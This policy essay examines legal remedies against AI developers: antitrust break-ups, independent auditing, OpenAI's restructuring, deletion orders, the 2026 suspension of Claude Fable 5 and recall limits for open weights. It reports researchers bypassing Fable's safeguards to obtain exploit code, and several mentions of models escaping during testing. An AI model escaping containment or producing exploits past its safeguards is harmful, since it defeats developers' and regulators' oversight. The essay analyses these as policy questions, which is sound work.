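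Mehta refused both in September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that he held that a court should order a sale only with great caution, and that the government had not shown that milder remedies would fail. A more drastic remedy required stronger evidence that illegal conduct had caused the monopoly, and Google's lawful work, including the quality of its search results, had also played an important part in keeping it on top. Chrome also depended so heavily on Google's engineers and computers that selling it would be "incredibly messy and highly risky".

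Google must instead stop making exclusive deals, including for its Gemini chatbot app, and must share some of its search data with qualified competitors for six years. It may still pay to be the default search engine, in contracts of up to a year. According to Promarket's *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025), Douglas Melamed and his co-author thought Mehta was right not to order a break-up. Melamed wrote the 1972 paper on property and liability rules with Calabresi.

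The government had a stronger case over Google's advertising technology. When someone opens a news site, the publisher's software, called an ad server, offers the empty space to advertisers through an exchange, which auctions it in a fraction of a second. Google owned the leading ad server, the leading exchange and a widely used tool for buying ads. It sent bids from that tool only to its own exchange, and gave the exchange's live bids only to publishers who used its ad server. Publishers who wanted live bids from Google's advertisers therefore had to use Google's ad server. The exchange charged 20 per cent of each sale for more than a decade without losing customers.

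The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Response to Google's Final Remedy Proposal* (2025) argued that no rule could keep up with Google. The company had used its control of the ad auction to favour its own exchange, first by giving it the earliest chance to buy and later by other methods. The department said that if Google kept both the ability and the financial reason to rig auctions, banning one method would only encourage it to find another.

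Judge Leonie Brinkema rejected the sale on 2 September 2026. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) gives a critical account of her reasons. Brinkema thought that a break-up would be too complex, that requiring Google's products to work as well with competitors' products as with each other would achieve the same thing, and that AI might soon disrupt the market. She also objected that the government had not found a buyer, although potential buyers had testified that they couldn't commit before inspecting the business. She did not think a court should order a sale merely to be certain that a company would have no incentive to break the law again.

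In her last point, she rejects the main argument for structural remedies, at least as a sufficient reason for one. If other judges agree with her, a claimant who wants to divide an AI developer will have to show that specific rules would fail, usually by trying them first. If rules fail to stop an exchange from fixing prices, the result is a few more years of high prices, but if they fail to control a model that could cause a catastrophe, the result might be that catastrophe.

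The European Commission looked at the same conduct and took the opposite view, saying that only a sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026).

Asking for a break-up can be useful even if the court refuses it. The Department of Justice (2026) reported that Google's executives kept offering new concessions while they were testifying, and that the company offered more after the trial. The department has an interest in presenting the result as a victory, but its account is plausible, because a company that could lose a whole business has a good reason to volunteer rules it would otherwise fight.

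Both Google cases are on appeal. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides in the search case jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the enforcers want to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others. The advocacy group Public Knowledge has asked the court to reconsider the sale of Chrome. Google and the government are also arguing in the trial court over what the existing order requires, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Lord Hoffmann predicted this kind of repeated dispute when he refused to order a supermarket to stay open.

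Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three losses and no wins in the federal government's recent attempts to break up big technology companies. The third loss differed from the others because a judge found in November 2025 that Meta was not a monopolist, so he never had to consider whether it should sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

### Whole businesses and selected assets

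Companies sell parts of themselves under government orders quite often, but mostly to win approval for a merger. If two chemical companies that serve the same region want to merge, the FTC may let them do so on condition that they sell some plants to a third company. In January 2017 the agency published a study of 89 such orders from 2006 to 2012. Its staff interviewed buyers, competitors and customers for 50 of the orders, and counted an order as a success if competition returned to its earlier level within two or three years.

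Every sale of a complete, running business succeeded. Sales of selected assets, such as a factory or a product line without the rest of the company, succeeded about 70 per cent of the time. A running business comes with staff, suppliers, customers and accounting systems that already work together. Someone who buys only selected assets has to assemble the rest, often with help from the seller, who will soon be a competitor. Some buyers discovered only afterwards that they lacked something essential, and they were reluctant to complain to the FTC while they still depended on the seller.

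The FTC was evaluating its own remedies, and the merging companies had agreed to these sales to get their mergers approved. A forced sale by an unwilling monopolist would probably go worse. The study still supports Mehta's worry about Chrome, which looks complete to its users but would have been sold as a selected asset rather than a whole business.

An AI developer would be hard to split into separate working businesses because its chatbot, programming tools and services for other companies may all depend on one family of models, trained by one research group in shared data centres. A buyer of the chatbot alone would have to rent the model from the seller. A buyer who also got the model might not get the people who know how it misbehaves. In an ordinary market, a failed sale of this kind leaves customers with a weak competitor, but here that competitor could also own a dangerous model.

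### Would splitting a developer make AI safer?

A court that splits an AI company could also give both halves the same model, because a model is a computer file that can be copied. Standard Oil's successors could not each have the same refinery. Suppose a judge splits the earlier example's $100 billion developer, whose model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, into two equal companies that both keep the model. If each company has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, the total risk roughly doubles. Each company can lose only $50 billion, so a $50 million precaution that halves its risk reduces its expected loss by $2.5 million, compared with $5 million before the split. The original company was already refusing to buy the precaution, and now two companies have to be persuaded to buy it. Thieves also have two places from which to steal the model.

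Breaking up a leading AI company could make disaster more likely by increasing competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a certain level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (certain disaster if it wins) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. Suppose that two teams know each other's skill and consider losing as bad as a disaster. The weaker team will take no care at all, so the stronger team can take only as much care as its lead in skill if it is to win. A lead of 0.6 allows a care level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If a court divided the leader into two equally skilled companies, neither would have a lead over the other, and the model predicts that neither would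 take any care.

Real developers don't think a rival's success is as bad as the end of the world, and they have customers, regulators and consciences. The model also assumes that each half would be as capable as the whole. If a court also divided the data centres, neither half could train as large an AI model, which might slow both down. But an undivided rival would then lead, and the court's order would not make that rival careful.

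The argument for a split is stronger if the fear is that one company will become too powerful to control. A government whose army, hospitals and tax office all run on one developer's models would hesitate to enforce an order that switched them off. With several suppliers, a judge could stop one of them with tolerable disruption. Researchers who objected to their employer's conduct would also have somewhere else to work. For someone who worries more about concentrated power than about accidents, these benefits may outweigh the added risk of a race.

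AT&T harmed MCI because it owned two particular businesses at once, so separating them removed the motive. Splitting an AI developer would not remove its motive to hurry a model to market, because each half would still earn more by releasing the first good product.

A judge would also need legal authority to order the split. Antitrust law gives that authority only against a company that has broken antitrust law, and carelessness with a dangerous model isn't a violation. Delaware, where many big American companies are incorporated, lets its attorney general ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers. But officials rarely try this against a large working business, and dissolving a developer would put its models up for sale.

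Bankruptcy can also change who owns a company. When a company owes more than it has, its creditors can take it over and restructure it. Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, faced claims far beyond its means. In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge approved a plan under which the Sackler family gave up ownership and a new company with a public mission took over the business. An AI developer that caused harm it couldn't pay for might go through a similar process. That would at least stop the same managers from taking large risks in the hope of saving the company, but it would happen only after the harm.

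### Separating the people who check

An AI developer does have one conflict of interest that resembles AT&T's. The company that profits from releasing a model also decides whether it is safe enough to release. A court or legislature could separate those two roles without creating a new competitor.

Accounting went through a similar change. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to independent directors. But the company still pays its auditor, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client.

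An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat went further. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of several hundred plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reported that these auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to record an illegal level of pollution as legal. The factories they audited also cut their emissions.

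The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors, an arrangement much closer to the system that failed in Gujarat than to its replacement. The government could instead collect a fee from each developer and assign the auditor itself. This would cost developers almost nothing extra, and they would lose only the ability to choose a lenient auditor.

Testing an AI model is harder than testing chimney smoke, which an inspector can measure with a probe and check against a known limit. No such limit exists for a model's tendency to escape, and two honest testers may disagree about it. An outside group also needs access to the developer's computers, its internal records and perhaps a version of the model without its usual refusals. Without them, it would be like a buyer who acquired selected assets of a company and found that the most important one was not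 included.

Some safety work cannot move to a separate company. The researchers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests have to work with the people who build it, often every day. A separate company could examine the trained model, investigate escapes and decide whether a release may go ahead. But if it also employed the people who know how to make models safer, the developer would have fewer of them.

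A court reluctant to impose this immediately could borrow the idea of a conditional sale from the Google search case, even though Mehta rejected it there. For example, it could order a developer to improve its containment of models during testing. If another model escaped within five years, an independent body would take over deciding whether to begin each large training run. The developer would lose control only after a failure it could have prevented, and everyone would know in advance what counted as failure. However, the developer would have a new reason to hide an escape.

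### OpenAI's restructuring

Two state attorneys general have already changed the governance of a leading AI developer on safety grounds, without a trial. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to make advanced AI benefit humanity. It later raised money through a company that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended that control. Attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it operates. After talks with both, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

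OpenAI completed a revised plan in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance the owners' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Jennings and Bonta agreed not to oppose the plan, on several conditions:

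- on questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests;
- a safety committee of the foundation can require precautions, up to stopping the release of a model that has met the company's own standards;
- the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one other foundation director had to be independent of it as well;
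- the attorneys general must receive notice before major changes to the company's governance.

The first condition changes the calculation that made damages so weak. Directors who may consider only the benefit to humanity ought to buy the $50 million precaution that directors who cared about the shareholders' money would have refused. In principle, this works whatever the company's assets are, and even if no one would survive to sue.

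In practice, the two attorneys general would do most of the enforcement, because shareholders have no financial reason to complain that directors thought about profits. The attorneys general would need to find out what the directors had discussed. Courts also give directors wide discretion, so it would be very hard to challenge a board that recorded its sincere belief that an early release would serve humanity, perhaps by keeping a less careful rival from getting ahead.

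The foundation also has little independence from the company. Nearly all the directors of one also sat on the board of the other, and the attorneys general would accept just two who did not. The foundation's shares were worth around $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, so it also gains when the company does well.

OpenAI's history is the best reason not to rely on formal control. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman. Almost all the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. A safety committee that stopped an important release could face the same threat. It would have a better chance of holding firm if an attorney general publicly supported it, and a better chance still if no competitor were free to hire the staff and release a similar model.

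Both of OpenAI's known escapes in 2026 happened while it was training or testing models, so the committee's power to demand precautions during development matters at least as much as its veto over releases.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years, challenged the restructuring through a private lawsuit. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and others had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to stop the conversion before trial, she called it a toss-up whether his gifts had created a charitable trust that he could enforce. But she wrote that if they had, turning a charity's money to private profit would be a serious and irreparable harm. She offered him an early trial on the trust question.

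By then Musk was demanding about $150 billion. The jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The restructuring and the conditions that Jennings and Bonta had attached to it remained in place.

Musk was poorly suited to enforce a charity's mission because he owned a rival AI developer, which would have gained from any order that made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. The law normally leaves enforcement to attorneys general because donors may have private motives. But the public then has to rely on two elected officials with many other duties, and on their successors, who may be less interested. Musk did have the resources to take his case to trial.

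### Antitrust law and the alleged slowdown agreement

Antitrust law can also hinder safety. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind those products in federal court in San Francisco. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes their claim that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this made the subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

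According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers object only to "collective restraint". They don't object to each company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law.

However, the developers say they can't slow down alone. The subscribers' own evidence includes a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In the model of a race, a team that takes more care than its lead allows loses to a team that takes less. An agreement would let all the teams be careful without changing which one wins.

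The companies will probably argue first that they never agreed to anything. Competitors may legally do the same thing at the same time, and four executives praising an idea in public haven't necessarily promised one another to carry it out. The subscribers will need evidence of a commitment, such as private messages about which training runs to delay. They will also have to explain what they lost. OpenAI paused its most capable training later in September, but it linked the pause to a model's escape.

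If the subscribers do prove an agreement, its safety purpose might not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled on an engineers' association's ban on price competition among its members. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider this, holding that companies can't defend an agreement not to compete by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that only Congress could make that exception. Lower courts are more lenient toward industry safety standards, and weigh their benefits against the loss of competition. An agreement that every model must pass a certain test before release would look more like a standard, while an agreement that nobody will train a larger model until next summer would look more like the engineers' ban.

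Judges have reason to be suspicious of competitors who say they are holding back for the public good. In 1969 the federal government accused the big American car makers of agreeing for years not to compete in developing pollution controls, in effect slowing down a safety technology together. The car makers settled the case. AI companies could likewise use a slowdown to save money on research or keep out newcomers while claiming to act out of caution.

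Small losses to many subscribers could add up to an expensive claim. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month, and a six-month slowdown makes their subscriptions 10 per cent less valuable. Each loses $12. Antitrust law triples damages, so the companies would owe $36 per person, or $1.8 billion in total. Class actions may therefore be powerful against companies that slow AI down, even though it is hard to use them to collect compensation for people whom AI has harmed a little.

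Amodei anticipated the problem and used his essay to ask the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety, while Altman thought the companies could begin without one. A promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute would not protect them from private suits such as this one, but a federal statute could. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence in antitrust cases. Officials used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether an agreement to slow AI development would qualify, and President Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

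## Withdrawing, recalling and deleting AI models

Splitting up a developer, or letting it agree with rivals to slow down, mostly affects models it has not released yet. If people are already using a dangerous model, an authority has to take it away from them or make it safer.

A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training and stores in files. When a company hosts a model, the weights stay on its servers and users send requests over the internet. The company can cut off access within hours, for everyone or for one country, and restore it just as quickly. It can also correct the model by retraining it or adding a filter that blocks certain requests, and every user gets the change at once.

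Deleting the weights goes further, but a company that keeps the training data can train a similar model again if it can afford the computing. Deleting only the training data does nothing to a finished model, which no longer needs the data to work. In December 2023 the German nonprofit LAION took down a huge index of online images after a Stanford researcher found links to child sexual abuse material in it. Image generators already trained with the index kept working. Researchers are developing ways to make a model "unlearn" particular data without retraining it from scratch, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains. An order meant to undo illegal training therefore has to cover the data, the weights, the backups and any later model built from the original.

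### The FTC's deletion orders

Lawyers use the term "algorithmic disgorgement" for an order to delete a model, because disgorgement means giving up what one gained by breaking the law. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) traces the remedy to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. The company was already insolvent, so losing its algorithms made little difference to it.

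The 2021 order against Everalbum mattered more, because that company was still selling facial recognition. According to the FTC, Everalbum told users of its photo app, Ever, that it would apply facial recognition to their photos only if they switched the feature on, but it switched the feature on automatically for most of them. It also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any model it had developed even partly from the illegally collected data.

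In January 2022 Paravision, formerly Everalbum, reported that it had deleted the models. The FTC had promised to publish a redacted version of the report after a privacy group asked for it, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. But this was the company's own account, and nothing public shows that an inspector searched its servers for copies. The company said it had already released a newer model trained without Ever users' photos, so it may have lost little by deleting the old ones.

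WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2022 over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. WW paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any models built from it. The education company Edmodo accepted similar terms in 2023. It is hard to tell how fully either company complied, because compliance reports normally stay in the FTC's files unless somebody requests them.

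The case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023 was closer to a safety recall. Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system often flagged innocent customers, whom staff then watched, banned or reported to the police. Its complaint covered the harm the system did as well as how the company had obtained the data. Rite Aid had to delete the photos and any models derived from them, tell its suppliers to do the same, and stop using facial recognition for security for five years. The ban probably protected customers more than the deletion did, because without it Rite Aid could have bought another system.

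The FTC has since become less keen on deletion. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given 3 million user photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that OkCupid paid no penalty and that the FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai certified in April that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), but it had held the photos for 12 years. Law360 reported that on the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said people regard deletion as one of "the more extreme measures".

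The FTC can also undo its own orders. It had barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering any tool that generates customer reviews, but set that order aside in December 2025 (JD Supra, *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*).

Nobody has yet made a frontier developer delete a leading model. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. The judge had already ruled that training a model on books was fair use. A developer whose training was itself illegal would have a weaker case for keeping the model. Even then, if only a small part of the data was at issue, a judge might hesitate to destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

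### ChatGPT in Italy, and Clearview AI

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing stopped young children from using it. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost immediately.

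The Garante then listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let people object to their data being used in training, and ask users their age. OpenAI brought ChatGPT back on 28 April with these changes, but the model was much the same. OpenAI said it could not yet correct false statements about people, and offered to erase those statements instead.

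Clearview AI copied billions of photos from the internet and sells police forces a tool that uses a picture of someone's face to find other photos of them. In 2022 the regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in their countries. The French regulator gave it two months to comply, then added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had sent no proof that it had done so. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview says that it has no premises or customers in the European Union and that the Union's privacy law doesn't apply to it.

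Britain's regulator also ordered deletion, but a tribunal overturned the order in 2023 because Clearview served only foreign police and security agencies. A higher tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025 and sent the case back.

OpenAI wanted Italian users, so losing them gave it a reason to negotiate. Clearview had no European sales to lose, and its servers were out of the regulators' reach. An authority whose power is limited to its own market can get a product removed from that market, but it needs power over the company or its assets to get anything deleted.

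### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

The US government has that kind of power over American developers, and it used that power very quickly in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

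Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received a letter from the government at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The letter ordered it to cut off both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says that Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone.

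The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce had mostly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this letter unprecedented, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described the letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

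It is doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. A user in Paris receives an answer, but the weights stay on a server in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and has said that potential access alone does not release a technology. The letter also covered all foreigners, although the rule it relied on concerns military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China.

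Commerce's best reply is probably that users can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, through distillation, which means training a new model on large numbers of the first model's answers. But the export rules on sharing source code with foreigners inside the country don't cover finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from them. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted the existing law went that far. A company sued over the order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

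On 26 June Commerce let a list of American organisations use Mythos again (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

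Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and limit Mythos to approved American organisations. The agreement resembled a consent decree, except that the parties negotiated it in private and no judge approved it.

Whether the danger justified the shutdown is still disputed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the technique could help produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. The models it tested included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights. If Anthropic is right, shutting down Fable did very little to limit what attackers could do.

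Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order setting up a voluntary system for testing advanced models before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and by 8 July it had approval for a wide release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, argues that no developer will treat such requests as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. Conner fears that a president could use this power to favour friends or punish enemies, and the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. In October, he wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration still had not published its testing framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

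Neither Conner nor Anthropic objects to the government having some power to stop a dangerous model, but they want Congress to define that power and set clear procedures. The Atlantic Council proposes that officials make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model and send the finding to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. Under these rules, Anthropic could have challenged the finding, but the 30-day limit would not have shortened the 19-day shutdown. Requiring ongoing harm would also, like *Winter*, block action against a catastrophe that was only possible.

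### The European Commission's new power

The European Union's AI Act provides a more formal procedure. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and ask a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

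The Commission can first open a "structured dialogue", in which the developer may offer safety commitments that the Commission then makes binding. This gives the developer a better chance to answer the evidence than Anthropic had, but will probably take much longer than an evening. The Commission had not announced any withdrawal by early December 2026. A developer could also comply by blocking European users, as OpenAI did in Italy, but neither that nor a sales ban in Florida would keep out an escaped agent.

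### What users lose

Withdrawing an AI model deprives some people of a useful tool and others of a means of defence. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders objected to the June order in an open letter. According to the EFF, a digital rights group, they argued that the order kept security teams from using the best models to find and repair software flaws. An industry source in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) warned that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if Washington could switch it off.

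The effect on work is harder to measure. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied programmers' output around the Italian ban. They first reported that output roughly halved for two working days and then recovered. With data on many more programmers, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones slowed down on routine tasks. They also found that more Italians looked for ways around the block. The ban lasted a month and the product was only four months old, so these results are a poor guide to what would happen now if a hospital or a bank lost a model its software depended on.

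Users can also become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Adam Raine's parents blame the same model for his death. A court that ordered OpenAI to withdraw such a model would have to consider the vulnerable people who confide in it, and might allow them a few weeks' notice to find other help.

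An authority can reduce these costs by letting users fall back on an older model, or by exempting those who need the new one most, as Commerce did with Mythos on 26 June. But the costs still matter. If a shutdown cost a model's developer and users $50 million a day, 19 days would cost $950 million. In the running example of a possible $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $1 billion, so the shutdown would be worthwhile only if it removed at least 95 per cent of the risk. Delaying a model's release costs less because nobody depends on the model yet.

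### Copies that nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable because it had kept the weights. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's help. The developer then loses control of the model, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it, and a user with some technical skill can often remove a model's safeguards with further training.

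In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model. Within about a week somebody had posted them on an internet forum. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but people kept sharing them and building new models from them. In January 2025 Italy's Garante blocked the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days earlier, so Italians could still run the model on their own or rented computers.

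A recall can fail even if nearly everyone obeys it. If 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99 per cent delete it, 1,000 copies remain, and the people most likely to keep theirs are those who plan to misuse it. Volkswagen's recall worked well with 85 per cent of the cars removed or repaired, because each one reduced the pollution. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, one copy kept by a person who plans to misuse it may be enough to cause the harm the recall was meant to prevent.

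An article in Tech Policy Press compares the claim that bans on open weights are useless to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have them. The comparison is partly fair, because removing a model from popular websites would stop many casual misusers, and an order to cloud companies could make the largest models hard to run, since few people own enough computers. But anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for free, which a gun owner can't do with a gun.

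Withdrawing a model also cannot take back what it has already produced. Fable was available for three days before Anthropic withdrew it. If somebody had used it to write an attack program, the program would still work, and a rival that had collected enough answers could have used them to train its own model. Similarly, the government could not take back the hydrogen bomb letter once a newspaper had printed it.

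The case for testing before release is therefore much stronger when the developer plans to publish the model's weights. Suppose a hidden flaw creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster in each month that people can use the model. If the developer hosts it and withdraws it after a month, the total risk is 0.1 per cent. If copies circulate for five years, the risk is about 5.8 per cent. A regulator could require developers to host each powerful model for some months before publishing its weights, so that the most obvious dangers appear while a recall is still possible. Hosting would not reveal dangers that appear only after users remove the safeguards, so testers would have to try removing them too.

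American officials may lack the authority to impose such a rule. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that the Court's rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Publishing weights may count as protected speech, and an agency would probably need clear permission from Congress to license it. Export law generally exempts software that its maker has already published, so a developer that posts its weights for everyone may escape the controls that Commerce used against Anthropic, even though its model, unlike Anthropic's, could not be recalled.

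## Mandated disclosure

Mandated disclosure forces a developer to tell the public, a regulator or a court when its model has a dangerous flaw. Officials were able to order the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 because researchers at another company had found a way around its safeguards. More often, only the developer knows about the flaw, and it has little reason to reveal it.

The audience affects what the company will reveal. A public report reaches customers, journalists and investors, but also competitors and attackers, so the company will leave out trade secrets and anything that would help someone repeat an attack. A regulator can receive those details in confidence, but the public must then trust the regulator to act on them. In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath, a process called discovery. Discovery can expose emails that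 no company would put in a report. But it begins only after somebody has sued, judges often keep the documents secret, and a settlement can end the process before anyone outside the case has seen them.

Disclosure makes people safer only if the company produces accurate information and someone who can act on it receives and understands it. The company must then change what it does, either because that person has acted or because it expects them to. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, describes much the same sequence and calls it an action cycle.

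### Factories, water suppliers and workplaces

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Less than a year later, a plant in West Virginia with the same owner had a smaller leak. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that made American factories report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, but did not require them to release less. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures in June 1989 as the Toxics Release Inventory.

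James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) examined 436 listed companies that appeared in the inventory. On the day the figures came out, they lost an average of $4.1 million each in market value, or about $1.8 billion altogether. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most sharply later cut their reported releases by more than others in their industries. The fall in price may have pushed them to do it, but a company whose figures shocked investors probably also had more room to improve.

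Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 45 per cent between 1988 and 1999. Some of that fall was only in the reported figures, since factories mostly estimated their releases and could change how they did so. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), and found that large reported drops didn't always appear in the monitor readings. They also checked the first digits of the figures. In many natural sets of numbers, about 30 per cent begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with a 9. The monitor readings followed this pattern, but the factories' reports for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that some of the reported numbers were poor guesses or deliberately false.

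The reporting threshold could also exaggerate declines in releases. A factory had to report many chemicals only if it used more than 10,000 pounds a year. A factory that used 10,500 pounds and released 4,000 of them could cut its use to 9,500 and drop out of the inventory. The inventory would then show a fall of 4,000 pounds, although the factory might still be releasing 3,600. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this effect could explain up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If the same were true nationally, which nobody has shown, the 45 per cent fall would shrink to 27 per cent, and part of that would be due to stricter air pollution laws.

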